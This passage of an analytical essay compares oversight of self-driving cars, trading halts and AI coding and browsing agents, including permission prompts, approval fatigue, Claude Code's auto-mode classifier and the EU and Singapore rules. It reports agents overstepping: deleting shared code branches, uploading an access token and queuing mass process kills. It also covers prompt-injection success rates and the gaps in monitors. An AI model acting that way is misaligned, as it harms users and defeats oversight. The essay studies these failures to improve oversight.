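A regulator can, however, combine the two. Regulation No. 157 already pairs its minimum with a general duty to give the driver sufficient time, and the British Act could produce a similar arrangement for each kind of vehicle. This combination seems better than a safety case alone. The authority still has to examine evidence, but the minimum gives the driver some protection if the authority misjudges a manufacturer's argument. For a new use with no evidence behind it, the first minimum would be partly a guess, and the regulator should expect to change it.

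Changing the response window sensibly requires data from real roads. The new UN rules oblige manufacturers to monitor their cars after sale and report safety problems. Consumer Reports wants American incident reports to include whether the system had asked the person to intervene or had begun a safe fallback, and how many miles were driven under automation. The mileage is needed because ten failed handovers would be alarming over a thousand miles but might not be over a hundred million. Records of successful handovers would be just as useful, since they would show how long ordinary drivers take outside experiments.

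### Few cars to learn from

There may be few such handovers to record. In August 2025, Hua and colleagues counted only three companies that had put conditional automation on the market: Honda in Japan, Mercedes in Germany and parts of the United States, and BMW in Germany. They also found that little was known about the systems' safety in real traffic. Mercedes and BMW have since pulled back because of limited usefulness and weak demand.

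The ten-second rule is part of what makes the product hard to sell, though neither company blamed it. The car must be able to drive itself for ten seconds after encountering a problem and then stop safely, which is expensive, yet the owner still cannot sleep or sit in the back. A manufacturer that can build such a car may prefer to spend a little more and remove the fallback user, as Mercedes plans to do after 2030. If others follow, Regulation No. 185 could matter mainly for driverless cars, and its provisions on handing control back to a person would get little use.

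## Mandatory pauses in automated trading

American stock exchanges have more experience than carmakers in interrupting software so that people can catch up. A trading program can buy and sell thousands of times a second, so nobody could approve each order. Instead, when prices move too far, the exchanges halt all trading for a fixed time, then restart it. A car waits for a response first and stops only if there is none.

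The exchanges write the pause rules, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves them. Most of the current rules are a response to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about twenty minutes.

### Five seconds in May 2010

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, jointly investigated the crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited version of their report's summary.

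Prices were already falling that afternoon because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the sale took 20 minutes. In a similar earlier sale, the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, trading partly by hand and partly with programs that considered price and time.

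The program's rule made sense only if heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. But much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells very rapidly, and they were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. If this kind of trading raises the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program set to 9% will raise its sales from 900 to 4,500, even though no new buyer has appeared.

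By 2:45:28, the E-mini had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, according to CME Group (2010). When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover.

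CME Group credits the pause with the rally, but it was describing its own safeguard, and nobody can know what would have happened without it. The regulators also thought the pause had helped. It seems to have done so by giving other traders time to place buy orders, not by correcting the selling program. After the pause, the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, more than it had already sold, and it sold them by about 2:51, while prices were rising.

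Many of those other traders were probably programs too. In the British simulator study, drivers took three to five seconds on average just to take control of a car. A person at a trading desk might cancel an order in that time but could not find out why the market was collapsing. According to the regulators, a pause allows traders to reassess their strategies and "algorithms to reset their parameters".

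CME still uses pauses this short. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a similar safeguard that gives customers a moment to adjust their orders and "re-establish the proper market prices". According to Databento, a market data company, the safeguard paused stock index futures several times on 9 April 2025, after a tariff announcement.

### When firms stopped on their own

As the E-mini began to recover, a second crisis hit individual shares. Many trading firms had each programmed their own systems to stop when prices moved beyond certain limits, in effect a safe fallback that let traders and risk managers assess the market before restarting.

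Staff at these firms then had to work out whether their data was wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether a catastrophe had happened that they had not heard about. Some firms came back with less attractive prices, and a significant number left the market completely. Others tried trading by hand but could follow only some of the shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

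With so many buyers gone, some sell orders were filled at *stub quotes*, placeholder prices that firms post when they have to quote a price but do not want to trade. Some shares sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

A firm that stops trading protects itself but leaves everyone else with one fewer buyer. If many firms stop while the market stays open, their withdrawal can cause the collapse it was meant to protect them from. The regulators therefore wanted to pause trading in the affected stock for everyone, which at least prevents people from selling when there are almost no buyers.

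### Fifteen seconds, then five minutes

The first rule of this kind, in June 2010, paused trading in a stock for five minutes after its price had moved 10% within five minutes. Some bad trades could happen before the pause. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market* (2019) describes how the rule was replaced by Limit Up-Limit Down, which blocks trades outside a band around the stock's recent price.

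According to the LULD Plan's official website, the band for large companies' shares is normally 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. For most other shares it is 10%. Shares priced at $3 or less have wider bands, and the bands for large companies double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

Suppose a large company's shares average $25. Nobody can trade them below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the lowest asking price falls to $23.75, the stock enters a *limit state*. Trading continues normally if, within 15 seconds, buyers take all the shares offered at that price or the sellers withdraw them. Otherwise, the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which can last another five minutes if necessary.

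The 15 seconds help separate mistakes from real news. If someone accidentally offers shares far too cheaply, other traders' programs will probably buy them almost immediately. If nobody wants the shares even at 5% below the recent average price, the price may need to fall further, and people need time to work out how far. *Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan*, from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes the pauses as accommodating "more fundamental price moves".

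The band follows the recent price, so it catches sudden falls but not slow ones. If a stock falls steadily by 1% a minute, its average over the previous five minutes will be only about 2.5% above its current price. Even allowing for small delays in updating the average, the price should stay inside a 5% band, so the stock could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without triggering a pause.

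### Halting the whole market

Slow falls can trigger the market-wide halts, because the halts depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. The SEC made the current version permanent in 2022.

| Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7%, before 3:25 p.m. | All US stock trading halts for 15 minutes |
| 13%, before 3:25 p.m. | All US stock trading halts for 15 minutes |
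| 7% or 13%, at or after 3:25 p.m. | Trading continues |
| 20%, at any time | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

Market-wide trading halts began in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Connault's *Price Discovery During Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* quotes their original aim, which was to give people an "enhanced opportunity to assess information during times of extreme market movements". The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022) gives much the same reason, and neither document guarantees that prices will stop falling.

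The thresholds have needed a lot of correction. The first were fixed point drops in the Dow Jones index, equivalent to falls of 12% and 19% in 1988. As share prices rose, the same point drops came to represent falls of only 4.5% and 7% by 1996. The exchanges raised the thresholds, but in October 1997 they still had to stop trading after a fall of about 4.5%, which the industry considered too small to justify a halt. The next thresholds were set as percentages. The lowest, 10%, was too high to be triggered by the flash crash, when the market fell 9%.

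The halts have also become shorter. In 1988 they lasted one or two hours. The SEC now considers 15 minutes appropriate for assessing the state of the market, but its order includes no measurement of how long this takes traders. The ten-second minimum for cars has the same weakness.

### March 2020

The current market-wide halts were first triggered in March 2020. The S&P 500 fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and each time the exchanges stopped trading for 15 minutes.

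The halts worked well mechanically. According to the SEC, more than 9,000 stocks and funds promptly stopped trading, and all reopened within half an hour of the end of each halt. Some options exchanges reacted too slowly, so about 5,000 trades went through after the halts began and had to be cancelled.

The exchanges also concluded that the halts had calmed the market, because prices became less volatile afterwards. The SEC called this evidence inconclusive. Three of the four halts came at or near the start of the trading day, so there was little or no earlier trading to compare with. Share prices are also usually most volatile early in the day, so volatility might have fallen without a halt. In some groups of shares, volatility rose after the halts. The SEC still found no apparent harm.

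That is a weak result for a rule more than thirty years old, but halts are rare and happen on unusual days, so their effect is hard to isolate. The case for them still depends mainly on the argument that people need time to think.

### More than a thousand pauses in a day

The single-stock pauses faced a much harder test on 24 August 2015, when American markets opened sharply lower after a global sell-off. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts. The S&P 500 fell by less than 6%, so there was no market-wide halt.

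Many of the pauses affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. Some of the funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, as SEC chair Mary Jo White said in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*. Traders would normally buy such a fund quickly because it is cheap, but they need to know what the shares it holds are worth, which is difficult if some of those shares have not opened for trading or are paused.

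In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy traced the fund pauses to a surge in trading and the withdrawal of traders who usually stand ready to buy and sell. Funds that closely followed the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. The pauses were therefore partly a symptom of the disorder, and their number alone doesn't prove they made it worse.

Reopening after a pause was also a problem. Katten's *Research Note Equity Market Volatility*, a law firm's summary of the SEC staff's analysis, mentions that exchanges lacked a uniform approach. Some stocks and funds also reopened and then paused again. Amendment 12, a later rule change, aimed to standardise reopening and reduce these repeat pauses, according to Markets Media's *SEC Moves to Amend Circuit Breaker Rules*.

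Pausing a single stock works best when the rest of the market is trading normally, because traders can use other prices to judge what the stock is worth. When hundreds of related stocks and funds pause at different times, each pause removes information that traders need to restart the others. A market-wide halt avoids some of this problem by stopping all trading at once.

### Selling before the halt

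A halt could also speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt. Traders who expect a halt when the market has fallen 7% have a reason to sell at 6%, and if enough of them do, their selling can trigger the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. In 2016, an SEC advisory subcommittee suggested raising the first threshold to 10%, citing evidence from China that selling pressure grew as the market approached a 7% limit.

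The exchanges' working group found no magnet effect in March 2020. On 11 March, the S&P 500 fell 6.07% but did not reach the 7% threshold for a first halt. On 16 March, it reopened after the first halt and fell as far as 12.18%, but did not reach the 13% threshold for a second. On the other three halt days, it fell to between 8% and 10% below the previous close after trading resumed. The working group concluded that the market had settled independently of the thresholds.

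This is thin evidence of a magnet effect. The index fell by at least 6% on five days that month, and the fall reached 7% on four of them, but that could just reflect a very bad month. On 16 March, the halt began one second after the market opened, so traders had almost no time to anticipate it. A better test would compare the pace of selling just above a threshold with the pace during similar falls when no halt was near. The incentive to sell early should be strongest near 20%, because that halt lasts for the rest of the day, but the index has not come close to this threshold since the exchanges adopted it.

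### A trigger outside the software

The program that sold the E-minis in 2010 could not detect that anything was wrong, so a rule requiring it to request intervention at its limits, as an automated car must, would have achieved nothing. The E-mini pause worked because the exchange measured the price and controlled whether anyone could trade. An outside trigger like this applies equally to good and bad software, and the developer cannot avoid it by building a program that never requests intervention.

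But an outside trigger needs a measurement that reliably indicates trouble. A program that buys the wrong shares for a client at normal prices will not trigger a pause. The measurement can also be faulty. After August 2015, the company that calculates the S&P 500 changed the prices it used, and in 2022 the SEC noted that the index still had no fully independent backup.

A mandatory pause also requires that somebody can stop everything at once without doing much damage. Exchanges can do this because every order has to reach them and halting trading is less harmful than stopping a car on a motorway. A halt still hurts people who urgently need to sell, and the exception after 3:25 p.m. exists because the SEC considers an orderly close at 4 p.m. more important than another pause.

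Nobody checks that traders are at their desks, either, though the exchanges require major firms to test every year whether their systems can receive halt messages and send orders afterwards. The market can reopen even if a trader misses the whole 15-minute halt. This is tolerable because a market, unlike a car with its one driver, has thousands of participants and needs only enough of them to be ready.

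That assumption is weaker at night. Bureaucracy Times' *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading* (2026) reports that NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange, is due to start overnight trading on 6 December 2026. The Limit Up-Limit Down bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., so the overnight session will have separate price limits of 20%, according to EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026). Clancy's *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* (2026) reports that participants at an SEC roundtable warned that such limits could leave shares trading at unrealistic prices. If bad news overnight makes a share worth 40% less, a 20% limit prevents sellers from lowering their price far enough to find a buyer.

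## How people oversee AI agents in practice

An AI agent usually has one overseer, so if that person isn't ready to respond, there may be nobody else who is, as there would be in a market. Some agents deal with this by asking permission before certain actions and waiting for an answer. Others pause unless the user stays at the screen. A growing number run freely and leave the user to interrupt if something looks wrong. Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have published their rules for these arrangements in some detail.

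### Asking and waiting

Claude Code works on a programmer's files and can run commands on their computer. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it can read files without asking in Manual mode, but it stops before most actions that change a file, run a command or use the network, and shows the user the proposed action. Anthropic's documentation for developers says that a request can stay open indefinitely and that the agent remains paused until it gets an answer.

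If the user doesn't answer, the agent doesn't run the command, so a slow answer only delays the work. But nothing checks whether the user is at the desk, or has read the command before clicking "yes".

Claude Code also asks multiple-choice questions, for example about which of several approaches to take. It normally waits for these answers too, but users can set a timeout. If the time runs out, the agent adopts the pre-selected option, as Tsukuboshi explains in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*. This setting is close to a veto window, because the agent goes ahead with that option unless the user responds in time.

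OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an agent that browses the web on a remote computer. The user can start a task, close their laptop and leave. The agent pauses when it needs information or a sign-in, and it asks for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or create a commitment, such as a payment. OpenAI doesn't mention a limit on how long the agent will wait.

OpenAI's *Notas de lançamento* (2026) announced ChatGPT Wallet in November. Purchases through it have an extra step in which the user reviews the merchant, the items and the total, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. This is a kind of readiness check because it confirms that the right person is present at the moment of consent, though it can't confirm that they read the total.

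All of this depends on the agent asking when it should. In Manual mode, the type of action triggers the prompt, so Claude Code can't skip one by misjudging the risk. OpenAI trained its earlier browsing agents to recognise for themselves when to ask. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that Operator, the first of these agents, asked in 92% of the cases that called for it, across 607 test tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, scored 91%, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and 100% for financial transactions. An agent that doesn't recognise an action as risky won't ask about it, and automated cars have the same weakness.

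### Staying at the screen

Operator also had a *watch mode*, the closest match among agents to a driver availability check. On websites where a mistake could be serious, such as email services, Operator paused when the user became inactive or left the page. It then showed a warning with two buttons, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task".

ChatGPT agent kept watch mode when it launched in July 2025. Once the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, the mode stayed on for the rest of the task. The agent paused whenever the user became inactive or navigated away from the conversation. OpenAI wanted users to catch the agent's own mistakes and *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker hides in a web page to hijack an agent that reads it.

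Watch mode had no response window. A car has to keep driving while it waits for the driver, but a browser can stop on the open page. The rule also doesn't define "inactive" in seconds.

The bigger weakness is that OpenAI wanted the user to supervise, but the rule only tested whether the user was present. Someone who kept the conversation open and occasionally moved the mouse could presumably pass the check while talking on the phone. A locomotive alerter has the same problem, because a tired engineer can keep pressing the button without paying attention.

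OpenAI has since withdrawn the products that had this feature. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* directs users to ChatGPT Work, which includes the cloud browser. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent in its Atlas web browser paused on sites such as banks to make sure the user was watching. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser based agentic work* said Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026.

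The instructions for the cloud browser don't require users to stay present, and being able to leave is one of its selling points. The agent still asks about the payment, but nobody has to watch the steps before it. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might revisit watch mode as its other protections developed, and it may have done so.

Whether that is safe depends partly on how easily a web page can hijack the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 attack scenarios repeated ten times each. With automated checks running, no attack succeeded against three Claude models, and 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used OpenAI's programming agent, not the cloud browser, and left out the safeguards in OpenAI's browser tools. Still, if roughly one attack in seventeen gets through, a person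 who is really watching a logged-in bank account could be useful.

### Running until someone objects

Since 14 August 2026, Claude Code has started new sessions on individual and team subscriptions in *auto mode*, unless the user has chosen otherwise. The user no longer approves each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains what happens instead:

1. The agent reads files and edits those in the current project without any review.
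2. For most other actions, a second AI model, the *classifier*, decides whether to allow them. It looks for actions that are destructive, affect things outside the project or go beyond what the user asked for.
3. If the classifier blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue.
4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to the user. If it is running without a screen through which to ask, it shuts down.

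The user can interrupt at any point, but the agent carries on unless they do. Anthropic also encourages the agent in this mode to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. The last step resembles a transition demand followed by a safe fallback, but only repeated blocks trigger it, so a single dangerous action that the classifier wrongly allows won't trigger it.

| Arrangement | How long the agent waits | What silence means | Readiness check |
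|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts (Claude Code, Manual mode) | Indefinitely | The action does not happen | None |
| Watch mode (Operator and ChatGPT agent, now withdrawn) | It pauses when the user goes inactive or leaves | The agent stays paused | Presence and activity |
| Running freely (Claude Code, auto mode) | It doesn't wait | The agent carries on | None |

Real products can combine different forms of oversight. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that this agent could ask for feedback and then, in some cases, go ahead if the user gave none.

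### What people approve

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% in its earlier post on auto mode. This is weak evidence that users review carelessly, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Effective oversight depends on whether people reject the dangerous ones.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers believed they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed.

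The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053). Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

This is direct evidence of approval fatigue, but even fresh reviewers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. The testers may not have cared much because the code wasn't theirs. An engineer about to wipe their own company's database has more reason to read the prompt. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agent can run longer without interruption, and it doesn't explain how it chose the dangerous commands. Even so, real users could catch dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did and still do worse than the classifier.

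The human testers would have added little as a second line of defence. They caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or 5%. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also have brought back every prompt that auto mode was meant to remove. A person who saw only a few doubtful cases might do better, but this experiment didn't test that.

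Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and had an AI model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and those with riskier work may have preferred manual approval, which would make it look worse than it is.

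Many users had already stopped reviewing commands before Anthropic changed the default. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking them, and many of these rules allowed nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. For these users, auto mode adds a review of commands that previously ran without one.

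People do reject some requests. Claude Code can research a task and write a plan for approval before changing anything, and users reject 39% of these plans. Many of these rejections probably concern design rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. A plan is also easier to judge than a single command. The employee merging customer records would learn very little from the 300th request to merge two entries, but she might well object to a plan that mentioned merging accounts with separate unpaid invoices.

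The approval data also cast doubt on OpenAI's estimate that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. Operator made 13 mistakes when OpenAI ran it without safeguards on 100 typical requests. Five were irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The agent asked for confirmation in 92% of cases, which is close to the estimated 90% reduction, so OpenAI seems to have assumed that users notice nearly every mistake they see.

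A permission prompt stops a mistake only if the agent asks and the person notices the problem, so the two probabilities multiply. If the agent asks 92% of the time and the person notices half of the mistakes, prompts stop 46% of them. If the person is no better than Anthropic's testers, prompts stop about 13%. A wrong email address may be easier to spot than a dangerous command, so the true figure for Operator was probably higher, but it would be unsafe to assume that people notice nearly every mistake.

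### What people interrupt

Users who stop approving each action can still watch the agent and step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how users' approval habits change with experience, using Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Manual mode was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%.

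Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of *turns* (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have shifted from approving each step to watching and intervening.

This is plausible, but the numbers also fit another explanation. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by declining, so they rarely need to interrupt. Without approvals, interrupting is the only way to correct the agent, so the rate will rise even if the user is paying less attention. The reasons people interrupt also have little to do with danger. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An AI model classified these reasons,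 and all the data come from one company's product.

Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, so the user may well still be at the screen when a typical turn ends. But at the 99.9th percentile, the length of a turn nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes in case something goes wrong, and the vigilance studies that Bainbridge cited suggest that they couldn't do it well.

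Agents can make up for some of this by stopping themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. Auto mode now discourages many of these questions, although a user who has walked away wouldn't have answered them.

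### Damage that takes seconds

Interrupting an agent only helps if it happens before the damage is done. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which agents used by its staff overstepped. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a shared server, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. The agents were acting to help but took more initiative than the user wanted.

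Auto mode has stopped some larger mistakes at the company. In one long session, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 units of running software and had queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic chose this example to promote the product. It gives no timings for any of these incidents, so they don't show how long a person would have had to react.

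Suppose an agent runs a harmful command that takes five seconds to finish, and the user glances at the screen once every ten minutes. The chance that a glance falls within those five seconds is 5/600, or less than 1%. On average, the user will find out five minutes afterwards. Checking every minute raises the chance to about 8%, but the user would still have to recognise the problem and stop the agent before the command finishes.

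Interruption is therefore good for correcting an agent that is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but nearly useless against a single quick command. Only a check by a person or another program before the command runs can stop it.

Irreversible actions are a small part of what agents do. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of a sample of nearly a million actions from businesses and developers using its models. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions in a session would take about four irreversible ones. A person could review four requests carefully if the system could reliably identify them.

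### Whether overseeing makes people worse at it

Anthropic responded to poor human review by giving most of the job to a classifier. Mitchell and colleagues start from the same problem but want developers and employers to support the overseer instead. They argue that people can't catch an agent's errors just by reading its finished output, and that testing beforehand can't cover everything a flexible agent might do. Somebody therefore has to supervise the agent while it works, but long use of AI makes people worse at this.

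In their account, the damage occurs in several ways. Skills fade, as Bainbridge described, and beginners may never acquire them. Experienced programmers start to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code must be right if it passes its tests. If a developer uses approvals to train its models, and tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, the models could also learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

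The tester study supports the argument about attention within a session. It provides no evidence on the slower loss of skill over months, and the paper's own evidence for that loss is mostly indirect. The training loop is a prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues don't claim to have observed it.

Some of the proposed measures test whether an overseer is still paying attention. One is to plant known errors in the agent's work and record whether the overseer catches them. If the overseer misses them, the employer could order a break, a change of task or retraining. Anthropic's experiment ran essentially this test. It changed only the text of the prompt, which shows that an employer could run such a test without risk.

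Measuring one overseer's catch rate this way takes many planted errors. If an overseer catches 10 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 28% to 72%. At one planted error a day, collecting that result would take a month of work. Planting errors more often would give a faster answer and might keep people alert by giving them something to find, but it would waste time and could make people dismiss a real problem as another test.

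An easier method is to track how long people spend on each review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Reviewers can also get faster as they gain expertise, so a short review is only a reason to look closer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this tracking is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to game the measure. An overseer who knows that quick approvals look bad can open the request, check their email and then approve it.

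They also recommend enforced breaks and rotating people between tasks or between working with and without AI. The tester study suggests a limit to how much this can help. If rest returned a tired reviewer to the level of a fresh one, the catch rate would rise from about 5% to 17%, a big improvement but still far too low. Changing what people review may do more. Mitchell and colleagues propose grouping related actions so that the overseer can judge them together, and the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with larger decisions.

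Another of their measures separates the overseer from anyone who benefits from an approval. The employee at the wholesale company wants the duplicate records gone before she goes home, so she has a reason to approve. A colleague in accounts would have less reason to, but would also know less about the job and need time to catch up.

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan unfolds, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Their reply is only partly convincing, because the interruption data suggest that users do adapt, although perhaps by scrutinising agents less.

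Some argue that better tools and explanations are necessary but not enough to solve the problem. Explanations can be wrong or lead people to agree before forming their own view, and no interface can fix the fatigue of a long session.

The remaining objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. The response is that nobody has demonstrated this, that current rules require oversight anyway, and that training AI on human preferences won't help if the humans have stopped judging carefully.

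The classifier is a harder challenge than any of these because it doesn't require the agent itself to be trustworthy. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks as a supplement to human review, but in the tester study human review added very little to the automated check.

The classifier's mistakes suggest that people would be better used to clarify what they have authorised. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes but had not said that it could overwrite the shared history. Only the user knows what they meant, so it is worth interrupting them with a short, specific question.

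## What current rules for AI agents require of overseers

Anthropic and OpenAI largely decide for themselves when an agent should ask its user a question and what it should do if the user doesn't answer. Carmakers have less freedom because UN Regulation No. 157 guarantees the driver time to respond, requires a readiness check, defines a safe fallback and makes the manufacturer produce evidence of compliance. The main rules for AI agents include some similar requirements, but they don't guarantee the overseer any minimum time to respond.

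### A stop button that somebody has to press

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but Article 14, its provision on human oversight, covers only "high-risk" systems. That classification depends mainly on the system's purpose. An agent that screens job applicants would probably qualify, whereas the wholesale company's agent, which merges customer records, probably would not. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

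Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions and interpret the output. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. All of this takes time, but the article sets no minimum. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a regulator could argue that an agent breaks the rule if it acts before anyone can read its plan. German traffic law is similarly vague, but the UN regulation supplies a specific time, and AI agents have no equivalent regulation.

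The nearest thing to a readiness check is a clause requiring the system's provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. A paragraph in the manual might be enough to comply, and knowing about the bias doesn't stop a tired person from clicking "yes". By contrast, a car with conditional automation must keep checking that its driver is available.

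The article also calls for a stop button, or something similar, that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". This is useful because the provider has to work out in advance what a safe state is. For an agent that merges accounts, it might mean finishing or undoing the current merger before stopping. But unlike a car that stops when its driver fails to respond, the agent carries on until someone presses the button, and the employee on the phone to her supplier won't press it if she isn't watching the agent.

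Human oversight under the Act is meant particularly for risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among these requirements. The remaining risks are likely to be ones that nobody anticipated, so they are also difficult for an overseer to recognise.

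Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively" and sets no test for this. An inspector can check in a minute that a stop button works, but finding out whether people notice when to press it takes an experiment, such as the one in which Anthropic showed testers dangerous commands.

### Two people for a face match

The article is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people's faces from a distance. Suppose a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned supporters. The stadium may not turn the visitor away because of the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If nobody checks the match, the default is that nobody may act on it, so the rule doesn't need a time limit.

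EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do the most harm.

Two reviewers can also let most dangerous commands through if each is poor at spotting them. Anthropic's testers let through 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If two such people reviewed every command independently, both would approve about 75% of the dangerous ones (0.864²), so together they would stop only about a quarter. In practice they would probably stop fewer, since a misleading description that fools one reviewer is likely to fool the other.

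### When nobody can reach the supervisor

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) specifically for agents. The framework acknowledges that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. It recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes actions and for irreversible ones, such as payments and permanent deletions. Unusual behaviour should also trigger a request for approval, for example if an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Under this advice, the wholesale company's agent should ask before it permanently deletes the leftover records, even if the AI Act doesn't cover it.

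IMDA recommends denying the action by default if human supervisors are unreachable. This is the opposite of a veto window and the closest any of these rules comes to the automatic stop in a car. But IMDA does not say how long an agent should wait before it treats someone as unreachable, which matters because a supervisor who hasn't answered after a minute may have gone home or may be reading the request carefully.

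Refusing an agent's action isn't always safe. If the agent has already moved half of a customer's invoices to a merged account, blocking the rest will leave the bills wrong. Someone has to decide before the job starts which steps belong together.

In one of IMDA's case studies, a person decides what the agent may do before it starts, which avoids the response-time problem. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total payment. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits. The director can take as long as necessary to set them, and nobody has to react quickly later. This works for payroll because the company knows roughly what the total should be. Such limits would be much harder to set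 for an agent investigating an unfamiliar software fault.

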